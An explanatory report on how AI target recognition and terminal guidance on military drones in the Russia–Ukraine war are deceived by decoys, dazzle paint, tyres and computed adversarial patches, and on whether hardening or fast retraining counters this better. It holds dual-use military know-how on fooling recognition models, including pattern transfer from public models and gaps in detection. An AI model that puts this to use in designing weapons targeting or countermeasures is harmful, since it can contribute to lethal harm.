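# Rapid software iteration as an answer to battlefield deception of AI

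## How is AI on drones deceived, and what are the two ways to answer it?

Many military drones now carry software that finds objects in a camera image or steers the aircraft into an object its pilot has picked. In this field, deception means any change to what the camera records that makes the software miss a real target or report a false one. An enemy might use an inflatable tank or an unusual coat of paint, for instance. Engineers can answer deception in two ways. They can make the software resistant to untried tricks before it goes to the front. Or they can field it early, watch where it goes wrong, and send out corrected versions faster than the enemy can invent new tricks. The second approach is associated mainly with drone units and manufacturers in the Russia–Ukraine war.

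Most of the evidence comes from that war, partly because of its scale. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre that draws on interviews with 38 people, reports that more than 500 Ukrainian companies produced 4.5 million first-person view (FPV) drones in 2025. The pilot of an FPV drone wears goggles that show the picture from its camera, and usually flies the drone, with its explosive, into the target.

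### What the software does

Automatic target recognition works in steps, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The software detects something of interest in the picture, classifies it, for example as a truck or a person, and then tracks it as it moves. The recognition model is the trained neural network that finds and labels the objects.

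Terminal guidance has the narrower job of steering the drone through the last stretch to a target that somebody has already chosen, even if the radio link drops. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) puts that stretch at several hundred metres. CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose camera-and-computer module costs about $50 to $100. The pilot spotted a moving truck in a zoomed part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square then appeared around the truck. One algorithm tracked the truck, another flew the drone, and a separate neural network kept refining the truck's outline.

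Terminal guidance is less exposed to false labels because a person has already chosen the target. The software does not have to establish that the object in the square is a tank, so an enemy gains little by corrupting the label "tank". CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the guidance on Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing strike drone, follows a moving object with strong contrast and does not classify it. Terminal guidance can still fail if the pilot picks a dummy or the tracking slips. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

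When a drone searches for its own targets, no human chooses the target. The Russian V2U runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely available recognition network, on an Nvidia computer module. The examples Ukrainian forces recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem, so nobody could have corrected them in flight. If the recognition model on such a drone labels a dummy as a vehicle, the error directly affects which target the drone chooses.

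### How far each function has spread

AI terminal guidance is now in large-scale use, though in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither army had used AI drones at scale. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use on short-range FPVs to 2025. Fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front, followed in 2026. Every mass-produced variant of Russia's Molniya drone comes with basic guidance software, and CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

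It is harder to say whether most drones now have terminal guidance. In September 2025, The Fourth Law and the manufacturer Vyriy Drone announced mass production of FPV drones with it. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, which sells these systems, expected most frontline drones to have similar ones within six to nine months. A year later, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that 70% of the drones the National Guard uses are fibre-optic, up from about a fifth. A fibre-optic drone trails a hair-thin cable back to its pilot, who stays in control until impact and so needs software much less for the last stretch.

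Target recognition has also spread, mostly as an aid to operators. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) reports that the software finds candidate targets and the operator confirms which are real, after which the drone needs no link. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person decides whether to attack. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026), an article by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, also reports that the technology cannot yet fully replace the operator.

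Estimates of recognition range differ considerably. CSIS gives an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Cheap analogue cameras may explain much of the gap.

Fewer drones work without an operator. The V2U is one, and another is the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026 and which detects and strikes targets on its own, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine expects AI may be taking the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027.

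### How a recognition model learns, and why unfamiliar pictures defeat it

A recognition model starts as a neural network, a long chain of sums whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. People prepare training images by drawing a box around each vehicle and attaching a label such as "tank" or "truck". A computer runs each image through the network, compares the network's boxes and labels with the ones people made, and calculates an error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network's outputs mostly match people's boxes and labels. Engineers then freeze the weights and copy the finished file onto a chip on the drone.

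Ukraine has plenty of video for this. The drone writer David Hambling told Forces News that the country held 228 years' worth of drone video in 2024 and could well have double that by 2026. But a cheap drone's chip has room only for a small model, and CSIS found that Ukrainian firms train such models on small datasets, which makes them quick to retrain. The small datasets presumably also mean that each model is trained on fewer kinds of scene.

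The network's weights reflect whatever accompanied the "tank" label in the training pictures, not a definition of a tank. That includes the outline of a turret, the shadow under the hull, and possibly the mud and treeline that happened to surround most of the tanks. This works well on similar pictures, but the output can't be relied on for pictures unlike them, which engineers call out of distribution. The network still produces a score for each label, and nothing indicates that the score is a guess.

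Suppose the software draws a box on the pilot's screen only when the score for "truck" passes 0.5. New paint that lowers a truck's score from 0.8 to 0.4 removes the box, though the truck is in plain view. Recognition can also fail when no enemy is trying to deceive the software. Some image recognition models failed in the desert, according to a commentary that The Republic of Agora (2023) republished.

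### Decoys, paint and computed patterns

A decoy can fool a model that is working correctly. Defense One (2025) reported that the Chinese company JX Gauss advertises a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts. If the copy is good, pictures of it closely resemble pictures of the real vehicle, so the model labels it as the real vehicle, as it was trained to do. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS says both that AI software counters decoys that deceive the human eye and that decoys are among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both can be true if the software succeeds only when it has already trained on the decoy or has another cue, such as missing engine heat.

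Paint and odd shapes are usually meant to hide something real, by making a vehicle look so different from the training images that the recognition software's confidence score collapses. Navies tried something similar against human observers in the First World War, when they painted ships in dazzle camouflage, patterns that made it hard for a submarine crew to judge which way a ship was pointing. A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute proposed reviving the tactic against algorithms, and Russian crews are trying a rough version of it by painting stripes on their trucks. The method is cheap and requires no knowledge of the enemy's software, but without that knowledge the painter cannot tell in advance whether it will work.

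An adversarial pattern removes some of that guesswork. The model's weights stay fixed, and a computer uses the model's own mathematics to adjust the colours of a patch step by step so that the error grows. The commentary in The Republic of Agora gives the example of colourful patches meant to hide aircraft. It urges caution because, as of 2023, researchers had mostly pasted the patches onto still images, whereas a sensor flying overhead records the target from many angles.

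The designer of a deceptive pattern also needs access to the drone's model, or to a similar one. Ukrainian firms encrypt their drones' software, which makes it hard to reverse-engineer from a captured drone. Yet developers on both sides build on publicly available vision software, and a pattern built against one model sometimes fools another, which researchers call transfer. An enemy could therefore develop patterns against a public model similar to the one on the drone.

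### Why jamming is a different problem

A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, which drowns out the pilot's commands, the video feed or the satellite-navigation signal. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, where they cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. Jamming does not affect the picture in the drone's own camera, so terminal guidance can counter it by locking on to the target from outside the jammer's reach and then steering the drone without its pilot. CSIS credits autonomous navigation with raising the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, but this estimate relies on interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems.

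Protection against jamming doesn't help against dummies. A drone with a perfect radio link, or a cable that can't be jammed, will still fly into an inflatable tank if the pilot or the recognition model mistakes it for a real one.

The two attacks help each other. A pilot with a clear picture might notice that a "tank" has a sagging gun barrel, but can't once jamming cuts the feed. Over time, as more drones become able to finish an attack without a link, jammers will probably protect vehicles less, which gives crews more reason to try paint and dummies.

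### Hardening and fast updating

Hardening is the work engineers do before fielding a model to make it resist deceptions that nobody has yet seen in use. They can train it on a wider range of scenes, process images before the model receives them, or combine the camera with another sensor. A thermal camera, for example, can show whether a vehicle's engine has run recently, which can help distinguish a real vehicle from an inflatable decoy. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, urged the US Department of Defense to develop robust models, preprocessing and data fusion in order to "vastly increase the resource costs" of an attack. Attackers would then need more resources, but the models would still be far from immune.

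Fast updating begins once the system is in the field. Retraining means training a model further on new examples, here usually pictures of the enemy's latest trick. An over-the-air update delivers the new software by wireless data link. A Ukrainian network of acoustic stations, which identify incoming weapons by their sound, does both. When a new type of drone appears, CSIS reported, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training and then upgrades all the stations remotely. Ukrainian engineers also retrain visual models against new decoys and camouflage, though a fixed listening post is presumably easier to update than a single-use drone.

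An army can do both. Zhang and colleagues asked for quick-response support teams alongside the robust models. RAND, the research organisation that published their work, concluded from the radio and radar contest of the Second World War that speed mattered in recognising when the enemy had beaten a device, withdrawing it, and issuing a new one. The disagreement is over how much of each to do, and especially how long to hold a model back for more work when a rough version could already be at the front.

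The argument is easy to confuse because people use the word "update" for three different things. Retraining produces new model weights, which change what a drone can recognise. New control or radio software changes how the drone flies or communicates, for instance by changing the order in which it hops between frequencies. New hardware means a different radio board, a better camera or a spool of cable.

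Much of the well-known speed of adaptation in Ukraine concerns radios and hardware. Molloy reports that FPV radio links worked mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023 and had spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025. In March 2024 a Ukrainian radio expert documented Russian drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, and Ukrainians copied them a week later. One manufacturer told her his company had built such a drone in 2022 but found the cable too expensive. Both changes were responses to jamming, and the week it took to copy the fibre-optic drones is a poor guide to how long a team needs to collect and label pictures of a new paint scheme, retrain the model and check that it still recognises everything it did before.

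## Why might fast updating beat robustness at fielding?

The argument for fast updating has five steps:

1. No recognition model that an army fields can resist every deception.
2. Armies discover most deceptions only once a system is in use.
3. Engineers can train a model against a deception once they know about it.
4. They can get the corrected model to the drones before the enemy finds its next trick.
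5. An army therefore gains more from updating quickly than from making the model robust beforehand.

The fullest case for fast updating appears in the Australian Army's journal, in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* by West, Keene and colleagues. They define robustness as the ability to keep functioning despite a range of disturbances, as an armoured vehicle does under repeated hits. They contrast it with tactical adaptability, the ability to quickly change how a unit fights in response to what it has just observed. In one of their examples, engineers update a drone's recognition model overnight so that it can identify a new enemy uniform by morning. The updates happen between engagements because the paper considers it unrealistic, with current technology, for a drone to relearn in the middle of a fight.

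### No fielded model resists every deception

Few people dispute this step. Zhang and colleagues, whose RAND study is sceptical about many attacks on AI, still wrote that no system is bulletproof. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls the models' dependence on specific features of their training pictures "brittleness". West and colleagues add that in war those pictures may be sparse or degraded, and the enemy may be deliberately misleading the camera.

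Keeping the model secret helps only a little. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network that sorted pictures into ten categories, such as cars and ships, with 73% accuracy. An attacker with a perfect copy of the network could add adversarial patterns to the pictures that cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had to gather separate training pictures, and who guessed the network's design wrongly, still cut it to 18%. The researchers changed every pixel digitally, which an enemy can't do to the view from a drone, so the test shows that the weakness exists but not how often it would matter at the front.

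A model trained to accept a much wider range of vehicles, including any oddly painted truck, as military would presumably accept more civilian trucks as well. Ukrainian drones hunt the striped Russian lorries on roads that civilians also use. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, an article on those lorries, the Belgian robotics specialist Geert De Cubber warned that a model trained on military buses shouldn't extend the label to school buses.

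The main disagreement is over how hard engineers can make it to deceive the AI. Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial patterns meant to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies, partly because the patterns are hard to make work outdoors. They added that ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. Their findings are therefore much less reassuring about paint and netting than about computed patterns.

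### Armies discover most deceptions in use

Some tricks are so odd that a test team might never think of them. West and colleagues recount an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. The training data contained no people moving like that, so the software did not recognise them as human. In 2023, photographs showed Russian aircraft with tyres laid on their wings. According to RFE/RL, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many vision models have difficulty identifying such a plane.

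Vehicles also change for reasons unrelated to recognition software. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, Kasapoğlu writes that Russian forces routinely add cages, improvised armour and camouflage. Those additions make Ukrainian models trained on older pictures perform worse. A crew that welds on a cage to stop explosives may unintentionally make its vehicle harder for a model to recognise.

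The Marines' success is awkward evidence for this step, though, because they beat the system in an exercise, by invitation and with no enemy involved. Zhang and colleagues recommend similar testing for computed attacks. Researchers publish most new methods openly, so a defence ministry can follow the literature and try the attacks itself, in simulation or with physical objects. An army that did this thoroughly would meet fewer surprises at the front. It is unclear how many fewer, because nobody seems to have counted how many of the deceptions seen in Ukraine a good test team would have found first.

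### Engineers can train against a known deception

In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues wrote that once a defender has detected an adversarial attack, it is "often trivial" to update the model against that specific example. They argue that if the defender discovers an attack, the attacker can use it only once. They note that decoys may even help the defender, because every false alarm provides a new training example.

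A model retrained to handle one striped pattern may still be fooled by a swirling one. Retraining also requires enough examples of the deception. When RAND successfully retrained a model against a deception, it had added the deception to radar images by computer, so it could make as many examples as it liked. For the painted trucks, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the model would need retraining on thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint. That many may be hard to get when the enemy has painted only a few dozen trucks, unless engineers can add the stripes to old pictures digitally.

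According to West and colleagues, Russian forces began using new camouflage and decoys in mid-2022 that confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. They say soldiers sent new pictures to volunteer engineers, who retrained the model and restored detection with a software patch within days. If this is right, the case demonstrates nearly the whole argument for fast updating. But the account gives no detection rates before or after the patch, and it relies on a news story about Ukraine's data collection and the CSIS report, not on testimony from anyone who took part. It is better evidence that the method is feasible than that it reliably takes days.

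The Marines' exercise supports this step less than it may appear to. West and colleagues predict that the Marines would not have had the same success on later days against a retrained system, but their account includes no second round to test this.

### The fix can arrive before the next trick

Armed forces already update some equipment at this pace. Electronic-warfare aircraft carry libraries of enemy radar signals, and specialists revise those libraries in or near the theatre of war when a new signal appears. West and colleagues point to an Australian unit that routinely produces these libraries, and want a similar unit for drones and robots. The new unit would create, check and distribute updates within 24 to 72 hours, perhaps every day. Commanders would approve limits in advance, such as which types of model the unit may change, so that each update would not need full recertification.

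The comparison shows that an army can organise fast distribution. It is weaker evidence about retraining, because adding an entry to a signal library normally doesn't change the others, while retraining changes weights that the network uses for every object. One advantage of cheap drones is their open-source vision software, which CSIS credits with speeding up both prototyping and continuing updates.

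The step also depends on how slowly the enemy adapts. *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (Blais, 2026) puts the average time to develop a countermeasure in Ukraine at six weeks. In September 2025 Cristian Coman, a scientist at NATO's communications agency, said in footage released by the alliance (NATO, 2025) that changes appeared on the battlefield "maybe every two weeks". Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, gave a range of two weeks to three months. These figures describe drone technology broadly, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly a crew can defeat a recognition model with paint.

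Repainting a vehicle may well be quicker than retraining a model. Humphreys told RFE/RL that any one pattern would have a short useful life, which favours the side doing the retraining, but he added that the Russians could then change the paint and start the cycle again. Photographs of a truck painted in black-and-white swirls had already followed the pictures of stripes. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation programme, said only that Ukraine was "continuously adapting too".

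Many armies outside Ukraine can't currently update their software quickly. West and colleagues found that Australian units usually can't change a model without going through several stages of certification, and that the forces have no uniformed specialists to make the change. NATO aims to cut the time it takes to adopt new technology from about a decade to 24 months, according to the UK Defence Journal. That target covers whole systems, but a buyer used to planning in years is unlikely to have a way to update software in three days.

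### Who accepts the conclusion?

West and colleagues write that frequent, fast improvement between contacts, not "static capability", guarantees the upper hand. Brull (2026) makes the bluntest version of this argument in *The drone war is becoming a race to adapt, rather than perfect*, claiming that the ability to innovate at speed will decide all modern conflicts and praising equipment that is "good enough for now". Robert Brüll heads FibreCoat, a German firm that makes conductive and radar-absorbing fibres for drones, so he has a commercial interest in armies buying quickly from small suppliers.

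Politicians have made similar claims. DroneXL (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his country must outperform Russia "in every technological cycle". According to UNITED24 Media, Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, wants a "subscription-like model" for Ukrainian drone expertise because drones develop weekly. Chatham House's *What Ukraine can teach Europe and the world about innovation* (2025) credits quick testing and iteration with giving Ukraine an edge over Russia's more centralised industry, but warns that technology alone is not enough.

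Nearly all of this concerns drones, radios and procurement in general, and could be true even if recognition models were slow to retrain. Ukraine's defence AI chief addressed the subject more closely when he said that the system with more data, and a better understanding of it, would gain the advantage (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). But his point also supports robustness, since engineers can use a large and varied collection of pictures to harden a model before fielding.

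Zhang and colleagues accept most of the steps in this argument but stop short of its conclusion, since they want both robust models and quick-response teams. The two recommendations reinforce each other, because robustness makes each trick harder to carry out and fast detection shortens the time it stays useful. They argue that if the defender processes images at several scales, an enemy who wants to hide something from aerial surveillance may need patterns as large as a football field. The enemy is unlikely to keep repainting an area that large if the defender can spot the pattern within a few days.

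The deterrent effect that RAND describes would be weaker against a strike drone that comes close, because a truck is much smaller than a football field and a crew can repaint it with a few tins of paint after each software update.

Kasapoğlu raises a different difficulty, which is that speed gives a side an advantage only if it is faster than its enemy. The war has pushed Russia, too, towards cheaper systems and faster development cycles.

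### The precedent of radar and jamming

Zhang and colleagues draw on Alfred Price's history of electronic warfare for their Second World War lesson about quickly spotting, withdrawing and replacing a beaten device. One trick aircraft used against radar in that war was chaff, a cloud of small reflective strips or fibres that fills a radar with false echoes.

People who argue for fast updating rarely mention withdrawing the device from use. For a drone with a human operator, this could be as simple as a message telling pilots to ignore the boxes the software draws until further notice. That might take only hours and be done well before any retrained model was ready. A drone that chooses its own targets has no such fallback, so its owner would have to stop launching it or accept the errors.

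The analogy is weakest when it comes to noticing the deception. A radar operator facing chaff or heavy jamming will usually see that something is wrong, because the screen fills with echoes or noise. When a recognition model misses a painted truck, the pilot's screen shows the road with no box around the truck, which at a glance looks the same as an empty road.

### How long does each part of a response take?

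Zhang and colleagues set out the response as a loop. They adapted it from the American military theorist John Boyd, who described conflict as a contest to observe, orient, decide and act faster than the opponent. Their version for an AI system under attack has these times:

| Stage | What the defender does | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Detect the threat to the AI | Highly variable |
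| Decide | Develop a software patch, another countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Act: software | Distribute the update | Hours |
| Act: people | Train personnel in the change | Weeks |

These are judgements, not measurements, and they assume a defender with good networks, since RAND was imagining a large US surveillance system rather than cheap drones kept in a cellar. Even so, they show that sending out the file over the air is the quickest stage. If a fix also requires pilots to change their habits, training them could take longer than all the engineers' work.

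Detection is the only stage for which RAND could give no upper limit. It depends on "luck and spot check frequency", or on statistical alerts, because a successful hiding trick produces no event to investigate. In RAND's scenario, people review the objects that the AI reports, so they may notice when a dummy tank has fooled it. They have time to look at only a small share of everything else, which is where a hidden tank would be.

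Suppose ten disguised trucks a day pass the cameras, each in its own clip, and reviewers spot-check one clip in 200. On average, they will see a disguised truck once every 20 days. Checking twice as many clips cuts the average to ten days, though an unlucky team could still wait a month. This assumes reviewers recognise the truck on sight, which is reasonable for stripes, since Humphreys says a human can easily see through that disguise. An alert could also help, for instance if the software suddenly detected far fewer trucks on a busy road, but traffic might have dropped for other reasons, such as rain or a successful strike on a bridge.

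This is why Zhang and colleagues want support staff who watch the algorithms for patterns of failure. An army with excellent engineers and a perfect data link could still respond slowly if nobody noticed that the algorithms were failing.

### A simple model of the trade-off

A short formula shows how the speeds combine. Countermeasure time, L, is how long the enemy needs to field a working deception after an update arrives. Response time, R, is how long the deceived side then needs to notice, retrain, test and distribute a fix. The drone's chance of success is p while the recognition model works and d while the enemy is deceiving it. One full cycle lasts L + R weeks, so over many cycles:

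Average success = (L × p + R × d) / (L + R)

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the trade-off, and do not come from any army's records. In every case d is 0.20.

| System | p | L (weeks) | R (weeks) | Share of time undeceived | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast updater | 0.70 | 6 | 3 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Hardened, slowly updated | 0.60 | 26 | 26 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Fast updater, quicker enemy | 0.70 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 0.40 |
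| Hardened and fast | 0.65 | 12 | 3 | 80% | 0.56 |

The fast updater averages (6 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.20) / 9, or about 0.53. The hardened system resists each new deception more than four times as long but averages only 0.40, because it remains vulnerable for half a year after the enemy beats it. With fixes that slow, it would have to resist each new deception for 130 weeks, or two and a half years, to match the fast updater. It could also match it by keeping its 26 weeks of resistance and cutting its response time to about five weeks.

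The fast updater's advantage depends on the ratio of L to R, not just on how quickly it updates. If the enemy needs only two weeks to find a new trick, the fast updater's average drops to 0.40, even though it updates as quickly as before. It would have to respond in one week to get back to 0.53. The average also drops to 0.40 if nobody notices the deception for an extra six weeks, because R rises from three weeks to nine. Detection, the stage RAND leaves unbounded, can therefore eliminate the advantage.

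The system that is both hardened and fast does best, at 0.56, though its lead is small in a calmer war. The lead would probably grow against a quick enemy, because a model that is harder to fool gives engineers more time. That fits RAND's advice better than the slogan about adapting rather than perfecting does.

The result depends heavily on some assumptions. The one that favors fast updating most is that d is the same for every system. A hardened model might fail less badly when the enemy deceives it, perhaps because its thermal camera still works when paint has fooled the ordinary one. If d for the hardened, slowly updated system were 0.40 instead of 0.20, its average would rise to 0.50, nearly level with the fast updater. Withdrawing a model that the enemy has beaten also raises d, to the level pilots can achieve without it.

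The formula also assumes that the enemy starts work on a new trick only when an update arrives. A real enemy can prepare several paint schemes in advance and use the next one as soon as the old one fails, which would push L towards zero. Deception also spreads gradually. Crews repaint trucks one at a time, so old and new patterns are on the road at the same time, and drones with different software versions fly over them.

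In the formula, each update fully restores p, but a hurried update may cause a regression, in which the new version fails on cases the previous one handled correctly. The formula also doesn't account for the engineers' time that updates take, or for whether each round of retraining makes the next deception harder to find.

An average can also mislead, because a commander may care less about success over a year than on the day of an attack. An enemy who understands this could save its best trick for that day. The formula also treats striking a civilian bus as no worse a failure than hitting an empty field.

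## How fast do the two sides in Ukraine answer each other?

Fast updating works only if the deceived side usually fixes its software well before the enemy finds another trick. General figures from Ukraine range from two weeks to three months, but they mix several kinds of change, so they don't show whether this happens. Evidence with dates is fairly good for radios and hardware, vague for tactics and very limited for recognition models.

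### Radios and hardware

In the first year of the full-scale war, drone units relied mainly on commercial quadcopters, which were easy to jam because their control signal used a standard frequency. Only months into the contest with the jammers, operators of the Mavic, a quadcopter from the Chinese company DJI, received new built-in software that let them change frequencies, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026).

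In 2024, Ukrainians copied Russia's fibre-optic drones in a single week, much faster than a response that takes months. But that week produced only a first copy, not enough drones for the whole army. The report that fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used came about two and a half years later. People who quote very different speeds for the same invention may all be right, since some are timing the first example and others its general use.

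Lauren Kahn, a research analyst at Georgetown University, describes the longer sequence in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. The spread of drones led both armies to invest in jamming. Better jamming pushed developers towards drones that work without a radio link and, more recently, pushed Ukraine back to the old method of steering by wire. None of these steps required anyone to notice that a recognition model was making mistakes, collect pictures of what had fooled it and retrain it.

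Fibre-optic drones then prompted a hardware response. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, writes in an article for the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, that these drones are harder to detect and impossible to jam because they send out no radio signal. Ukraine responded with interceptors, which are drones that hunt other drones. Units first tried this with drones they already had. Many brigades now have interceptor teams with their own sensors and command posts, and Ryan reports that the interceptors cost much less than the Russian drones they bring down.

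Some interceptors use machine vision too. Meduza reports that by 2026 Ukraine had been fielding AI-enabled interceptors for more than a year. Russia's Yolka carries no warhead and destroys drones by ramming them. Russia built it for the battlefield and later adapted it to chase larger long-range drones. It reportedly works less well when launched towards the sun.

### How Russia responded to the interceptors

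According to Ryan, Russian drone units then studied Ukrainian videos on social media to learn what the interceptors could do. They flew their drones higher and painted them to make them harder for Ukrainian operators to spot. They also found ways to detect an approaching interceptor and take rapid evasive action.

These measures take very different amounts of work. A commander can order crews to fly higher the same afternoon, and painting a drone takes little longer. Detecting an interceptor presumably needs an extra sensor and either software or a pilot quick enough to react. Ryan says only that Russia adapted "very quickly", without giving a number of days or weeks, so his account is better evidence of the variety of Russian responses than of their speed.

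Russians habitually watch Ukrainian videos, which can shorten the time they need to develop countermeasures. Every clip of a successful interception also teaches the side that lost the drone. A side that published less might well keep its advantage for longer, though it would have less to show donors and its own public.

Russia also spread its countermeasures widely in a short time, which Ryan attributes to its superior industrial capacity. This complicates the common view that Ukraine adapts quickly and Russia slowly, because an army that finds an answer second can still be the first to have it on most of its drones. For the same reason, countermeasure time should be measured up to the point when a trick protects a good share of the enemy's equipment, not when it is first photographed.

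### Recognition models

The main cases look like this when sorted by what changed:

| What changed | Example | Reported speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio software | New frequencies for Mavic quadcopters | Months into the jamming contest | Meduza |
| Hardware | Ukrainian copy of Russia's fibre-optic drone | One week to a first copy | Molloy |
| Tactics | Russian evasion of interceptors | "Very quickly" | Lowy Institute |
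| Recognition model | Ukrainian patch against new camouflage and decoys in 2022 | Days | West and colleagues |
| Recognition model | Ukrainian response to striped trucks in 2026 | "Continuously", with no dates | RFE/RL |

Only one of the two entries for recognition models includes a time, and that account is second-hand. The Ukrainian acoustic network's one-week update is better documented, but it involved sounds rather than images. None of this evidence supports applying the two-week or six-week figures to retraining vision models.

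Secrecy may explain part of the gap. A radio frequency is hard to hide because the enemy can listen for it, and a fibre-optic drone leaves its cable lying across the fields. New model weights leave no such trace, and a Ukrainian firm that announced it had retrained its model against stripes would alert Russian crews to change their paint. The public record would therefore look much the same whether Ukraine was retraining its models every week or doing so rarely and badly.

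The enemy's side of the contest is easier to follow, because anyone with a camera can photograph a deception. Three Russian cases have dates.

### Tyres on bombers

Russian ground crews began laying old tyres on the wings of bombers around August 2023, according to *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026). A satellite photograph from 28 August shows a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and along the top of its body.

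The original threat may have been missiles rather than drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* notes that Ukraine had received Storm Shadow cruise missiles, and that news emerged around the same time that it was using a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile. The Storm Shadow has an infrared camera in its nose, and the Neptune version reportedly does too. The missile compares the camera's image with stored pictures of the target. This matching does not require a trained neural network, but it can fail for a similar reason, since a wing covered in tyres no longer resembles the stored picture.

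In September 2024, Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said that tyres on a plane make it hard for trained models to identify. Presumably the rows of tyres break up the smooth surfaces and straight edges that wings have in the training pictures. The War Zone treats her remarks as confirmation of why Russia put tyres on its planes. The quoted remarks explain how tyres can affect a model, but they include no test results or evidence of what Russian commanders intended.

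Moore's main concern was how long a response takes. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures themselves and send them to retrain a model as soon as they saw that the enemy had changed something. If the response took six months and the enemy put something else on the wings the next day, she said, the military would be "spending inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain".

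An invented example illustrates how bad her case would be. Suppose a drone succeeds 70% of the time while its model works and 20% of the time while the enemy is deceiving it. If retraining takes six months and each fix lasts one day, the average stays at about 20%, so retraining makes almost no difference. Cutting the retraining time to three days would raise the average only to about 32%, because the model would still be deceived three days out of four. If the enemy needed 60 days to change the trick, three-day retraining would raise the average to about 68%.

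Unlike the enemy in Moore's example, Russia kept using tyres on its aircraft's wings. Footage from June 2025, almost two years after the first photographs, still shows them. Russian bases also tried other methods. By March 2024, British military intelligence had counted painted silhouettes of aircraft at nine air bases, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK Defence Intelligence reports on Russia's failed attempts to disguise aircraft* (2024). Perhaps the tyres still worked, or perhaps old tyres cost so little that nobody saw a reason to remove them.

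The British assessed that these disguises were unlikely to reduce losses significantly. The June 2025 footage of Operation Spider's Web may look like proof of that. In that operation, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at several air bases. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) found that the drones reached aircraft with tyres on their wings. Two landed on the radar domes of a pair of A-50 surveillance planes, one covered with tyres and the other with what looked like sandbags.

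However, people outside Russia were steering those drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Software may have helped to pick out weak points such as fuel tanks, and Ukrainian planners reportedly trained it on old Soviet bombers in a museum. A pilot who can see a bomber under a layer of tyres doesn't need a model to recognise it. The raid therefore shows that tyres don't stop a human pilot, but it doesn't show how they affect a drone that has to find the aircraft itself.

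### Dark paint on warships

The Russian navy started repainting its own ships slightly earlier. On 22 June 2023 the frigate Admiral Essen appeared at Sevastopol with black or very dark paint over its bow and stern, and at least three more warships followed, according to H I Sutton's *Russian Navy’s New Deceptive Camouflage To Protect Kalibr-Armed Warships*. All four carried Kalibr cruise missiles, which made them valuable targets. In some conditions the dark ends make a ship look shorter.

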